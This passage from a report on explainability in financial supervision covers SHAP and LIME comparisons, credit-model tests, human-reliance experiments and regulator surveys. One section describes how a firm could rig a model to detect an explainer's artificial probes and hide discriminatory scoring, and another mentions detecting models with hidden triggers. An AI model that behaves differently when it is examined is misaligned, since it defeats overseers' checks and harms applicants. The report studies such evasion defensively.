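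### When methods disagree

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, compared the explanation methods SHAP and LIME on a model trained with 26,064 loan applications. The model combines four sets of boosted trees with a neural network. The two methods' lists of the ten most important inputs had eight in common, which Pratama and Tseng take as agreement on which inputs matter. However, the model has only 17 inputs, so two lists of ten drawn at random would share about six. The methods also ranked the inputs differently. The correlation between their rankings was 0.43, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A correlation that high could easily have arisen by chance.

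The order in which a method ranks factors matters because American lenders normally give an applicant no more than four reasons for a refusal. Two methods that pick the same top ten factors can still produce quite different lists of four if they rank those factors differently.

Explanations can also differ because the models do, even when their predictions match. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest on the same diabetes data. The models agreed on 94% of cases, but even when they agreed about a patient, SHAP could give different explanations. Similarly, Pratama and Tseng's combined model relied heavily on the lender's grade for each loan, while a logistic regression relied more on the interest rate and earlier defaults. Lenders tend to charge higher interest on loans with worse grades, so the two models may have used much the same information through different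 variables.

None of these comparisons shows which explanations, if any, are wrong. To find out, researchers have to test the stated reasons against the model's behaviour.

### FinRegLab's comparison on credit models

FinRegLab, an American non-profit research organisation, ran such a test with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, two of the economists behind the theory of targeted descriptions. The researchers took 3,000 credit card applicants whose predicted risk of default was above 10% and treated them as refused (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*). Five companies that sell explanation tools each named the four inputs that contributed most to each refusal, and the researchers did the same with free versions of SHAP and LIME.

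The researchers then looked for other applicants who had similar values to the refused person on those four inputs. If the four inputs were the real reasons, the model should have refused these applicants too. In a separate test, they changed the four inputs, where possible in the applicant's favour, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. For comparison, they repeated both tests with four inputs chosen at random. The complex models in the table are boosted trees and a large neural network, each with hundreds of inputs.

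| How the four reasons were chosen | Complex models: look-alikes accepted | Complex models: change in predicted risk (points) | Logistic regression: look-alikes accepted | Logistic regression: change in predicted risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive values | 4% | −4 | 9% | −7 |
| LIME | 28% | +1 | 18% | −12 |
| At random | 33% | 0 | 27% | +1 |

For the complex models, SHAP's reasons were much better than chance, but LIME's were hardly better than chance. LIME did well on the logistic regression, perhaps because the simple model LIME fits is also a weighted sum. So an explanation tool that a bank has validated on its old model may fail on the new one.

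The results also depend on how the user ranks the SHAP values. The best results came from taking the four largest positive values, which belong to the inputs that most raised the applicant's predicted risk. Some tools ranked by absolute size instead, so the reasons they gave for a refusal could include facts that had counted in the applicant's favour. With one of these tools, the complex models accepted 24% of the look-alikes. A lender could make this mistake by choosing one wrong setting and still truthfully say that it uses SHAP.

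Even the successful tools often identified different inputs. For the complex models, two tools that used the largest positive SHAP values shared an average of 1.8 of their four reasons, compared with 0.3 for two LIME tools. Much of this disagreement was over detail, such as whether a mortgage payment was 30 or 60 days late. When Blattner and colleagues grouped the inputs into 14 broader categories, the SHAP tools shared an average of 2.3 reasons.

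A tool might pass the look-alike test by naming any input that usually goes with a poor credit record, even if the model barely uses that input. The researchers therefore also changed the input most closely correlated with each stated reason. Changing the reasons picked by the largest positive SHAP values always had more effect than changing the correlated inputs. For LIME, this was true in only 56% of cases.

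These results are reassuring about what SHAP can identify, but not about whether applicants can use it to get accepted. Changing the inputs named in all four reasons got at most 15% of the refused applicants accepted by the complex models, because each of the hundreds of inputs has only a small effect. The companies also had to suggest changes that would get each person accepted within a year. For the boosted trees, they suggested an average of 62 changes per person, which were enough for only 36% of applicants. One tool got 98% accepted, but it suggested an average of 235 changes per person.

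Explanations were also a poor guide to repairing a model. When lenders' models treated ethnic groups differently, some explanation tools could identify the inputs most closely linked to the difference. But removing those inputs did little to improve fairness and made predictions noticeably worse. Methods that built fairness into training worked better.

The study has limits. The credit bureau hid the names of some inputs from the companies, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Nobody knows the true reasons for the models' predictions, so Blattner and colleagues could only compare the tools with each other and with chance. They published the results without company names, so a bank can't use the results to choose a supplier.

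### When the explainer has an interest

The companies FinRegLab tested were trying to find the right reasons, but Bordt and colleagues ask what happens when the party giving the explanation would rather hide them. They call a setting cooperative if everyone wants the best explanation, as when developers look for faults in their own model. They call it adversarial if the parties giving and receiving the explanation have opposing interests, as when a bank refuses a loan and the applicant wants to prove discrimination.

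Bordt and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations fail in adversarial settings because a complicated model has no single true reason for an output. An explanation method describes only some aspect of how the model behaves, and many descriptions are equally defensible. The bank can therefore choose the method, its settings, the reference group and even the model, then present the explanation that is hardest to contest. It doesn't have to falsify anything, and an examiner can't show that another choice would have been more correct. In the invented case, a bank that wanted to draw attention away from its thin capital could compare itself with other thinly capitalised banks.

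A firm willing to cheat could also design its model to mislead the explanation method. LIME and SHAP explain a model by running it on artificial cases, many of which look unlike any real applicant. A lender could add a component that detects these cases and makes the model score them on income alone, while it scores real applicants using postcode as a substitute for ethnicity. The explanation would then name income as the reason for discriminatory scores. According to Bordt and colleagues, researchers had shown by 2022 that they could manipulate explanations by exploiting how a model behaves on unrealistic cases. A firm could also manipulate the reference group. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by Laberge and colleagues titled *Fooling SHAP with stealthily biased sampling*.

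Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the firm's explanations and test the model directly. For instance, the examiner could look for discrimination by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode. Even without access to the code, this would expose the model with the hidden component, provided the applications were realistic enough for the model to process them as it does real ones.

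This is good advice for an examiner who knows what to look for. Nobody can test every combination of hundreds of inputs, but an explanation can suggest where to start. In that case, the examiner rather than the bank should produce the explanation, and can focus it on the suspected conflict of interest. Bordt and colleagues also leave open how much an examiner can establish just by running a model. Their evidence comes from simulations on public data, so it shows how much freedom a bank has but not how often banks abuse it.

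The same argument applies to an authority that explains its own model. Inside the authority, analysts and supervisors want the same thing, so the setting is cooperative. But once the authority raises a bank's capital requirement because of the score, it has an interest in giving reasons the bank can't contest. The bank then has as much cause to distrust the authority's choice of explanation method as a refused borrower has to distrust the bank's.

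### Language models that put reasons into words

Few officials or applicants can make sense of a column of SHAP values, so some developers have a language model turn it into prose. Pratama and Tseng did this for their credit model. They averaged the SHAP and LIME results and gave the four strongest factors to phi-2, a small language model, marking whether each one raised or lowered the risk. They told phi-2 to write two or three sentences that named at least three factors and used no figures, and they turned off random word selection.

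In one audited case, phi-2 wrongly stated that three of the four factors raised the applicant's risk, when according to SHAP and LIME they lowered it. An applicant who believed the text might try to change something that had helped.

Pratama and Tseng blame this partly on the explanations they gave phi-2, in which income raised the predicted risk almost as often as it lowered it. This mix is weak evidence of a fault in SHAP, because a low income should raise the predicted risk and a high one should lower it. It also doesn't excuse the error, since the prompt gave the direction for this applicant. A language model may write what is usually true of a factor instead of using the figure it was given.

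One audited case can't show how often this happens, and phi-2 has only 2.7 billion parameters, so larger models may make fewer mistakes of this kind. But careful instructions didn't prevent the error, and Pratama and Tseng recommend checking the text after the model writes it. A program can look up each factor in the list of reasons and compare its direction with the one given in the text. This check takes little compute, but it only shows that the text matches the SHAP and LIME results, which may still misdescribe the credit model.

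When a language model rates a bank itself and gives reasons, an authority has no such list to compare them with, but it can still test the reasons by changing the file. Suppose it asks a language model to rate 200 banks, then adds a line to each file saying that the previous examiner considered the bank sound, and asks again. If 50 ratings change and the stated reasons mention the previous examiner in only 10 of those cases, the other 40 explanations seem to leave out what changed the rating.

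Some of those ratings might have changed anyway, because language models choose their words partly at random. The authority should also run the original files twice. If 10 of the 200 ratings change between those two runs, the added line probably caused only about 40 of the 50 changes, and the explanations left it out in about 30 of those 40, or 75%.

The authority can also test a reason the model does give, as it would with any other model. If the rating stays the same when an analyst replaces falling deposits with normal ones, deposits weren't decisive, although they may have been one of several problems that were each serious enough to produce the rating. Such tests cover only the changes someone thought to make. A language model that always mentions the previous examiner's opinion might still be influenced by the bank's name without mentioning it.

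### What a supervisor may infer

Suppose the explanation in the invented case, with 7 points for leverage and 5 for funding, passes the tests: near-identical banks get near-identical reasons, changing the leverage or funding figure moves the score more than changing any other input, and the authority's own analysts ran the checks. The supervisor may then conclude that the model's score for this bank, compared with the banks in the reference group, depends mainly on leverage and funding. That is enough to choose which files to open first and to discount the warning based on information unavailable to the model, such as a parent company's contract not to withdraw its money.

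A supervisor cannot conclude from a faithful explanation that the model is right, because an explanation can faithfully describe a useless model. Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier on real breast cancer diagnoses, where it was 96% accurate, and then trained it again on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two versions were hard to tell apart. The supervisor therefore still needs to back-test the model.

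The explanation also does not show that more capital would make the bank safer, because an input can raise the score without causing distress. If the authority wants to order the bank to raise capital, it needs evidence about causes, which none of these methods provides.

If the bank produced the explanation for its own internal model, passing the tests shows only that the stated reasons fit that model. The supervisor would still have to ask which other methods, reference groups and models the bank tried before choosing these.

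## Explainability programmes and experiments: what explanations do to people's reliance

A faithful explanation is useful to a supervisor only if it leads to better decisions, and checking this requires testing people as well as software. The largest effort of this kind was an American research programme that ended in 2021. Other researchers have tested AI advice on civil servants, employment counsellors, retired police officers and online participants who decided on real loans. People generally like getting explanations, but their decisions often don't improve and sometimes get worse.

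### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds research for the US military. In 2015 it began planning a programme for people who depend on a system's advice, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide which of its recommendations to investigate. A supervisor with a list of 60 banks faces much the same problem. The programme ran for four years from May 2017.

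The planners assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, in which deep neural networks were the most accurate models and the hardest to explain, and decision trees were the least accurate and the easiest to explain. They therefore wanted a range of new techniques that would give some users a deep network that was easier to explain and others a readable model that was more accurate.

Eleven teams built the systems, and a separate team studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA asked the psychology team to summarise existing theories, turn them into a computational model of explanation, and check that model against the programme's results. The team could not build the computational model and produced descriptive models instead. Developers therefore still cannot calculate whether an explanation will help a particular user, and have to test it on people.

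About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the tasks, in person or by video. The other 10,800 worked unsupervised, for instance on Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. DARPA had planned to compare the teams on common problems but decided it would learn more if they worked on different problems, so the results don't show which team's method was best.

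*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, one of the programme's managers, lists the main findings. Users preferred decisions that came with explanations. The explanations improved users' performance only on tasks hard enough for people to need help, and were more useful when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. But interpreting an explanation takes mental effort, which could make performance worse. Being able to correct the system raised trust significantly more than explanations alone. In one project, users gave a self-driving car written rules for situations its training had not covered, which improved both its safety and their trust in it. A supervisor might similarly tell a model that a bank's largest depositor is its parent company.

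The slides give no effect sizes for these findings, so the findings are more useful for deciding what to test than for estimating how much explanations help. In another of the programme's studies, radiologists saw whether a model had diagnosed a collapsed lung, along with similar images from its training data. They became better at predicting the model's diagnosis than at predicting the condition itself, so testing how well people predict a model may not show whether they can tell when it is wrong.

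The programme also produced evidence against the trade-off its planners had assumed. A technique called Guided Zoom uses explanation software to find the parts of an image a neural network relied on. It compares them with the parts that mattered in training, and can correct the prediction if the two don't match. Turek gives its accuracy on three sets of images whose categories look very similar, such as variants of the same aircraft. The last column is calculated from his figures.

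| Images | Ordinary network | With Guided Zoom | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% | 15% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% | 11% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% | 11% |

The gains are modest but consistent. No person takes part in the correction, however, so they don't show that explanations improve human decisions.

### Project Noor

The BIS Innovation Hub in Hong Kong is developing a prototype, *Project Noor*, that could give bank supervisors their own explanation tools. Its partners are the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. Supervisors would use the tools to see which factors influenced a bank's model, how much changing those factors would alter a decision, and whether the model treats similar customers alike. Banks would remain responsible for explaining their models, and the project does not aim to set standards. But supervisors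 who run the explanation methods themselves no longer depend on the bank's choice of method, which Bordt and colleagues identified as the main weakness of explanations from an interested party.

DARPA's programme offers some support for this use. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool for finding sabotaged models, which work normally until a hidden trigger makes them fail. According to Turek, a person using the tool did better than the automated detectors of the time. Examining a bank's model is similar, because the examiner is looking for faults and has time to experiment.

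BIS still described Noor as ongoing in August 2025, and its project page gave no results. A working prototype would not by itself show that the tool is useful. To test that, BIS could plant known faults in several models, let some supervisors examine them with Noor and others without it, and count how many faults each group found.

### Trust, reliance and decision quality

Experiments on AI advice measure stated trust (how much people say they trust the system), reliance (how often they follow its advice) and decision quality (how often their final decision is right). An explanation can change one of these without changing the others.

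For a yes-or-no decision, reliance and quality are connected by

share of right decisions = a × c + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

Here a is the share of cases in which the advice is right, c is how often people follow right advice, and w is how often they follow wrong advice (the over-reliance rate). Suppose an explanation only makes the advice more persuasive, raising both c and w by 10 percentage points. The share of right decisions then changes by 10 × (2a − 1) points. If the advice is right 80% of the time, that share rises by 6 points, even though people are no better at telling good advice from bad. If the advice is right only 30% of the time, the share falls by 4 points.

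The second case is closer to a supervisor's. In the invented example of 1,000 banks, only 16 of the model's 60 warnings were right, so accepting an extra 10% of them would add 1.6 true warnings and 4.4 false ones. This would still be worthwhile under the earlier assumption that a missed bank costs as much as 50 inspections. An authority that tests explanations should therefore count both kinds of error and weigh them by cost.

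*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) measured over-reliance in a pilot study on lending, which did not require participants to have lending experience. Participants followed wrong advice 62.0% of the time without explanations, 62.5% with a list of the inputs that mattered, and 70.9% with an explanation based on predicted outcomes. Participants varied widely and this was only a pilot, but it provided no evidence that a list of important inputs, the kind of explanation SHAP produces, protects people from bad advice.

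Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, studied trust, reliance and quality together. They asked 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 online participants to choose where on a map the police should patrol. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes, made a choice, saw a simulated AI assistant's choice and could then change their own. Some got no explanation, and the others got one in words, pictures or both.

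Officers who got both words and pictures rated their trust at 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other officers. Each group had only about three officers, so one enthusiast could account for the gap. The online participants found explanations with pictures more useful than no explanation, but their trust was no higher. No kind of explanation made people in either study better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice.

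Officers chose the right place in four rounds on average and online participants in three. The researchers had arranged for the AI to be right in four rounds and the notes in five, so an officer who always followed the notes would have done better than the average officer. Half of the officers wrote that they had reasoned for themselves before looking at the AI's recommendation. When an explanation was hard to follow, twelve of the online participants accepted the AI's answer because checking it was too much work.

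### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is a tendency to defer to an automated system despite contrary information, or to stop looking for it. Psychologists have documented this bias well in aviation and healthcare. Selective adherence is a tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype and to question it otherwise. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, tested for both in three experiments in the Netherlands. The experiments varied the source of the advice and gave no explanations, so they show how people treat an unexplained score.

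Participants acted as members of a school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's written assessment and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The experimenters told everyone the score was 95% accurate, but told some it came from an algorithm and others it came from human consultants. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to choose which source to believe. The table shows how many followed the score and dismissed that teacher.

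| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from experts |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The citizens treated the two sources alike, but the civil servants followed the algorithm's advice significantly less often than the experts'. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the civil servants' response mainly to the timing of the survey, which took place in February 2021, weeks after the childcare benefits scandal had brought down the government. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of how public bodies use algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the experts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

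To test selective adherence, the experimenters gave the lowest-scoring teacher either a typical Dutch surname or a Moroccan one. They counted only the responses of participants of Dutch descent.

| Participants and source of the score | Followed it for a Dutch name | Followed it for a Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, experts | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
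| Civil servants, experts | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that citizens followed both sources selectively, but their evidence is thin. Across both sources, the share who followed the score rose from 8.6% to 12.3%, which is statistically significant only on a one-sided test. Most of that rise came from people who thought the score came from experts, although the experiment was too small to establish a difference between the sources. The civil servants showed the opposite pattern and were more lenient towards the teacher with the Moroccan name. They may have learned from the scandal, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think, or may have given the answers that seemed proper in a survey by a panel with links to the government.

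A study of real decisions gives stronger grounds for concern. In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score before deciding whether to detain someone awaiting trial. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite a 2018 paper by Stevenson as finding that judges released more people at first but had almost returned to their old habits within a few years. Judges were also more likely to overrule a low risk score for a black defendant than a similar score for a white defendant.

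Bank supervisors may still be prone to automation bias despite the Dutch results. The participants saw the contrary evidence next to the score, whereas a supervisor may have to search a bank's loan files for days to find it. The participants also encountered the system only once. In aviation, people work every day with automation that is nearly always right, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect that experience with good algorithms could make officials more deferential too. Danielsson and Uthemann predict the same for financial authorities.

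### Explanations that contradict experience

The most direct evidence on officials who receive explanations comes from a public employment service in the EU. Its counsellors must assess whether each person who registers is likely to be unemployed for a year or more. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, gave 156 counsellors a model that rated this risk as low, medium or high. In three job centres, 77 counsellors saw only the rating and a risk score. In three others, 79 counsellors also saw the six inputs that had influenced the rating most, according to SHAP. All 156 counsellors could overrule the model. The researchers later checked who had stayed unemployed.

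For 5,728 people whom the model had rated as high risk, counsellors who saw explanations were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those who did not. When the explanation listed a college education among the reasons for the high risk, accuracy fell by a further 10.4 points. The model associated a college education with longer unemployment, while counsellors tended to believe the reverse. Most of the further drop came from cases in which counsellors overruled the model.

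Seeing college education on the list also made counsellors more confident if they kept the model's rating and less confident if they changed it, though many still corrected it.

Nothing here suggests that the explanations were unfaithful. For a high rating, the counsellors saw the inputs that had raised the risk most. This version of SHAP did best in FinRegLab's tests on credit models. But a counsellor can't learn from a SHAP value why graduates in this group might struggle to find work. Wan and colleagues think the counsellors also needed to know how the model had learned the pattern, and to find out afterwards when they or the model had been wrong. The counsellors got no such feedback.

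Since only six job centres took part, the general loss of 3.5 points might reflect differences between the centres, such as their local job markets. Such differences are less likely to explain the extra loss of 10.4 points, which compares the gap between the two groups in college cases with the gap in other cases. The pilot ran from October 2019 to June 2020, so the pandemic may have changed who found work. Wan and colleagues also accept that staff sometimes have information the model lacks, so a disagreement could improve the decision. An organisation can't tell in advance whether a disagreement will improve the decision or make it worse.

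DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion from a field experiment in a large fashion company. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, they found that staff may perform worse with an algorithm they can interpret.

These results help explain why users' preferences are a poor guide to choosing explanations. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) asked 698 people which explanations of AI decisions they preferred and why. Many favoured those that fitted what they already believed. On loan approval, for example, they picked explanations that mentioned income or employment because they were sure those mattered. A supervisor who chooses between two explanation tools by preference may therefore pick the one that challenges their assumptions less often.

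### Explanations that people avoid

In most experiments, participants see an explanation whether they want it or not. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) let them choose whether to see one. Participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender and decided on real loans of $10,000. An AI rated one of two unemployed borrowers as low risk and the other as high risk. The preregistered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), called for 2,500 participants from the online platform Prolific.

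Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk ratings, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, and others received a dollar if the loan was repaid. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the study, reports that those whose pay depended on repayment were more likely to look at the rating and 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

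Participants seem to have avoided the explanations because of what they might reveal. Some explanations showed that the AI had counted a borrower's race and gender as reasons for the higher risk, and people who saw this were 7.4 points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally instead of following the AI. Participants whose pay depended on repayment could avoid having to choose between their pay and equal treatment by not looking. When Chan replaced race and gender with an irrelevant detail, such as whether a phone number was odd or even, the effect of pay on avoidance almost disappeared.

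A supervisor's pay doesn't normally depend on whether a loan is repaid, so the result applies more directly to bank staff. It gives supervisors a reason to ask whether staff open the explanations that a bank says it provides. But officials can also have motives for not looking. An explanation might show that a model flags small banks for a bad reason, and the official who reads it may then have to stop using a convenient tool. An authority could remove the choice by putting the explanation in every file, but it couldn't ensure that officials think about it.

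In a second experiment, Chan left out fairness and found another reason why people neglect explanations. An AI had rated a past borrower as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason, and were then told that the borrower had spent those two years studying full time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because participants could now discount the rating if it was based on the gap. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan took them through the reasoning.

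The supervisor who knows that a bank's main depositor is its parent company is in the same position. Brief training might therefore help such a supervisor more than a better explanation method would.

### Getting people to check

Explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make wrong advice easier to detect. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) studied this with mazes. In one experiment, all participants saw the AI's answers to hard mazes, and half also saw highlights drawn on the maze. Each participant earned a bonus of one cent for some correct answers and 50 cents for others. They relied less on wrong answers when the bonus was 50 cents, which suggests that over-reliance is partly a choice about how much effort to make.

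A maze suits this kind of explanation because anyone can follow a highlighted path and see whether it runs into a wall. With a list of SHAP values, a supervisor can see that funding added 5 points to a bank's risk score but can't tell from the list whether 5 points is right. A language model's summary of a loan file is more like the maze if it gives a page number for each claim, because the supervisor can check the claim against the page.

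*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) reviews earlier experiments, including one from 2021 by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, and finds that explained recommendations have had little effect on decisions, with some exceptions. Most explanations take extra work to use, and in some of the studies reviewed, most participants did not engage with them. Those who did became overconfident, even when the explanation contained no useful information.

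One remedy is to make people decide on their own answer before they see the advice. Miller describes a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues that tested this and two similar methods, together known as cognitive forcing. Participants followed wrong advice slightly less often, but their overall performance did not improve significantly. They also liked these methods least, so an authority that chose its system by staff preference would have rejected the kind that best protected staff from bad advice.

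Instructions may also help. In a field experiment described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers whom the researcher encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically made more accurate and fairer decisions than those who accepted them automatically. Giving such an instruction costs an authority almost nothing, although the effect could wear off as the instruction becomes routine.

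Language models make the problem more pressing because they can write a convincing case for any recommendation. Researchers from Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington tested this on 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals (Wright, 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*). According to Okoone's company blog post *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a recommendation to pass or reject a proposal, given without an explanation, brought the evaluators closer to the verdict of four experts. Adding an explanation written by a language model cancelled the gain. Evaluators became more willing to reject proposals when the model advised it, so they passed fewer weak ideas but rejected more good ones.

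The four experts could be wrong too, and these accounts are second-hand. Still, the result is consistent with how persuasion works. A bank supervisor faces a similar danger, because they might read a well-written argument that a troubled bank is sound and accept it without opening the files.

Miller would drop the AI's recommendation, so that users have no answer to simply accept. In the approach he calls evaluative AI, the user proposes an answer and the system supplies evidence for and against it. A supervisor might suggest that a bank is short of stable funding, and the system would list the deposits that support this view and the contracts that contradict it. The supervisor could then test whether bad property loans are the problem instead.

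This proposal rests on research into how experts make decisions, and Miller presents it as a framework for future work. He recommends it for important decisions that come up rarely and leave time to explore the options. It therefore suits a decision to raise a bank's capital requirement better than the yearly choice of 60 banks from 1,000, where the authority uses a model because no one can study every bank. The system could also mislead users by leaving out evidence, and a user who started with the wrong ideas might never ask about the right one.

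### From online participants to supervisors

Most participants in these experiments were not officials. They worked alone and online, usually for small sums, on tasks that were new to them. Supervisors know their banks, have colleagues to consult and may have to defend a decision years later. If higher stakes reduce over-reliance, as they did with the mazes, supervisors should be more careful than online participants. But supervisors also have heavier workloads, and the mazes contained everything participants needed to check the AI's answer.

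Expertise lets a supervisor recognise bad advice, but the employment counsellors were professionals too, and their firm beliefs about graduates made their decisions worse once the explanation showed that the model's advice conflicted with those beliefs. Online participants who have never met an unemployed graduate might not have reacted the same way. An experiment on the public could therefore understate both the harm that explanations do to experts and the benefit when experts know something the model doesn't.

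The Dutch experiments show that generalising from the public to officials is risky. Citizens and civil servants did nearly the same task, and neither group followed the algorithm more than it followed the experts, but they responded to the teacher's surname in opposite ways. The scandal may explain that difference, but any authority has its own recent history that could affect its staff in the same way.

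The exact figures are the results least likely to hold in other settings, partly because experimenters decide how often the AI is wrong. In the policing study, it was wrong half the time. An over-reliance rate of 62% among people new to lending is also weak evidence of the rate among bank examiners. A more general lesson is that people's opinion of a tool is a poor guide to how well they use it. In the policing study, online participants found explanations with pictures more useful but were no better at telling good advice from bad, and participants in the study by Buçinca and colleagues least liked the methods that protected them best. If staff say in a survey that they trust a tool, an authority shouldn't accept that as evidence that they use it well.

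It could instead run an experiment of its own with old cases whose outcomes are known. Staff would assess banks from past files, with the names removed, and would see the model's warning with an explanation for half of the files and without one for the rest. Suppose they are right 70% of the time without explanations, and the authority wants to be able to detect a rise to 80%. With the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% risk of a false one), the number of files it needs in each half is about

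7.84 × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 290

That makes 580 assessments, or 29 each for 20 supervisors. In practice the authority will need somewhat more, because assessments by the same person tend to be similar. It should include enough files in which the model was wrong, since those show whether an explanation helps staff to resist bad advice. Detecting an improvement of only 5 points takes about four times as many assessments. Most authorities could not manage that many alone, but several that share a tool could.

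## Surveys and deployed systems: how authorities use AI advice now

Financial authorities often name opacity as a risk of AI, but few say it has kept them from using AI. Most are still at an early stage of adoption, and poor data and a shortage of skilled staff hold them back more than opacity does. The tools they describe in public mostly help staff read documents or choose cases, and the benefit they report is usually time saved. They rarely publish how often a tool is wrong. The best-known failure, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, involved an opaque model, but the law and the tax authority's policies caused more of the harm.

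### Where the 18% figure comes from

*Financial regulators need to build ethics into their AI systems*, an opinion article by Resch in American Banker, reports that 18% of agencies cite "black box" concerns, the inability to explain what an AI system produces, as a major barrier. The figure comes from the *State of SupTech Report 2025*, which the Cambridge SupTech Lab and Digital Transformation Solutions published in December 2025. Suptech is technology that supervisors use in their own work. Lehtmets (2025), in *InsurTech4Good.com Weekly Newsletter*, puts that year's sample at 148 authorities from 105 countries, so 18% is about 27 authorities.

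Other surveys suggest much wider concern. The World Bank report *Artificial Intelligence for Financial Sector Supervision* (Boeddu, Feyen and colleagues, 2025) asked 27 authorities in emerging and developing economies to name the top five risks of using AI for supervision. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 130 regulators, along with firms and AI suppliers.

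| Survey | Authorities | Subject of the question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of SupTech 2025 | 148 | Opacity as a major barrier | 18% |
| Boeddu and colleagues | 27 | Opacity among the top five risks of their own use | 70% |
| Garvey and colleagues | 130 | Opacity among the top risks of AI in finance | 56% |
| Garvey and colleagues | 130 | Explainability as critical or important to their objectives | 78% |

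These figures are consistent because one measures risks and the other measures barriers. The 70% of respondents who count opacity among the main risks may never have had a project stopped by it, and the 82% who didn't report it as a barrier may still be uncomfortable with black boxes.

The World Bank survey also shows how highly authorities rank the problem. Each authority's top choice earned five points, and lower choices earned fewer. The last column shows each risk's points divided by the number of authorities that chose it.

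| Risk | Authorities that chose it | Points | Points per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data security and privacy | 18 | 71 | 3.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 16 | 69 | 4.3 |
| Lack of transparency in AI systems | 19 | 55 | 2.9 |
| Over-reliance or malfunction | 13 | 42 | 3.2 |
| Dependence on outside suppliers | 14 | 41 | 2.9 |
| Inaccurate outputs | 14 | 37 | 2.6 |

More authorities chose opacity than any other risk, but they tended to rank it in the middle, below leaks and cyberattacks. African authorities chose it more often (13 of 17) than the rest (6 of 10), though with so few authorities the difference could be chance. None of the African authorities had yet used AI for core supervisory tasks, so they were answering from expectation rather than experience. Authorities elsewhere, many of which were looking at more advanced uses, also put inaccurate outputs among their top five risks.

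### How much AI supervisors use

Objections that an authority can't explain a tool's output arise only once it has got fairly far with the tool. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues report in an article for S&P Global how far the 148 authorities had got with generative AI, which produces text or images. For 36% it was not yet applicable to their work, 30% were in an initial exploration phase, 16% had pilots and 16% had deployed it to a limited extent. Only 2%, about three authorities, described sustained use. In the same survey, according to Resch, 64% of authorities said their data were fragmented or inconsistent. An authority that can't combine its own records will run into that problem long before it has to explain a model trained on those records.

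Estimates of how many authorities use AI vary with what counts as use. Resch's figure of 67% includes those that are only exploring it. Garvey and colleagues count 18% as scaling AI up, 33% as piloting it, and 48% as either exploring it or doing nothing. Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* gives a rise from 24.2% to over 75% in one year, but only 35 institutions supplied data, and their most common use was summarising. That measure counts an authority whose staff summarise reports with a chatbot the same as one that ranks banks with a risk model.

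Some published figures are mislabelled. CGAP's *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion* first states that 85% of authorities in advanced economies and 53% in emerging ones use AI-powered suptech, but later gives the same percentages for suptech with or without AI. The second version is more plausible, since only 30% of the 120 emerging-market authorities surveyed were piloting AI tools or deploying them on a limited basis.

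Garvey and colleagues found that supervision was the main use. About 31% of regulators were piloting or using AI to watch markets for misconduct, 27% to supervise firms' defences against money laundering and 25% for consumer protection. Some also used it to analyse consultation responses, draft rules and screen licence applications, including "fit and proper" checks on the people who want to run a financial firm. These checks deserve particular attention because a poor result can end a named person's application, whereas a market alert leads to an investigation. In the EU, that person might argue that the score was itself the decision, as the applicant in the SCHUFA case did.

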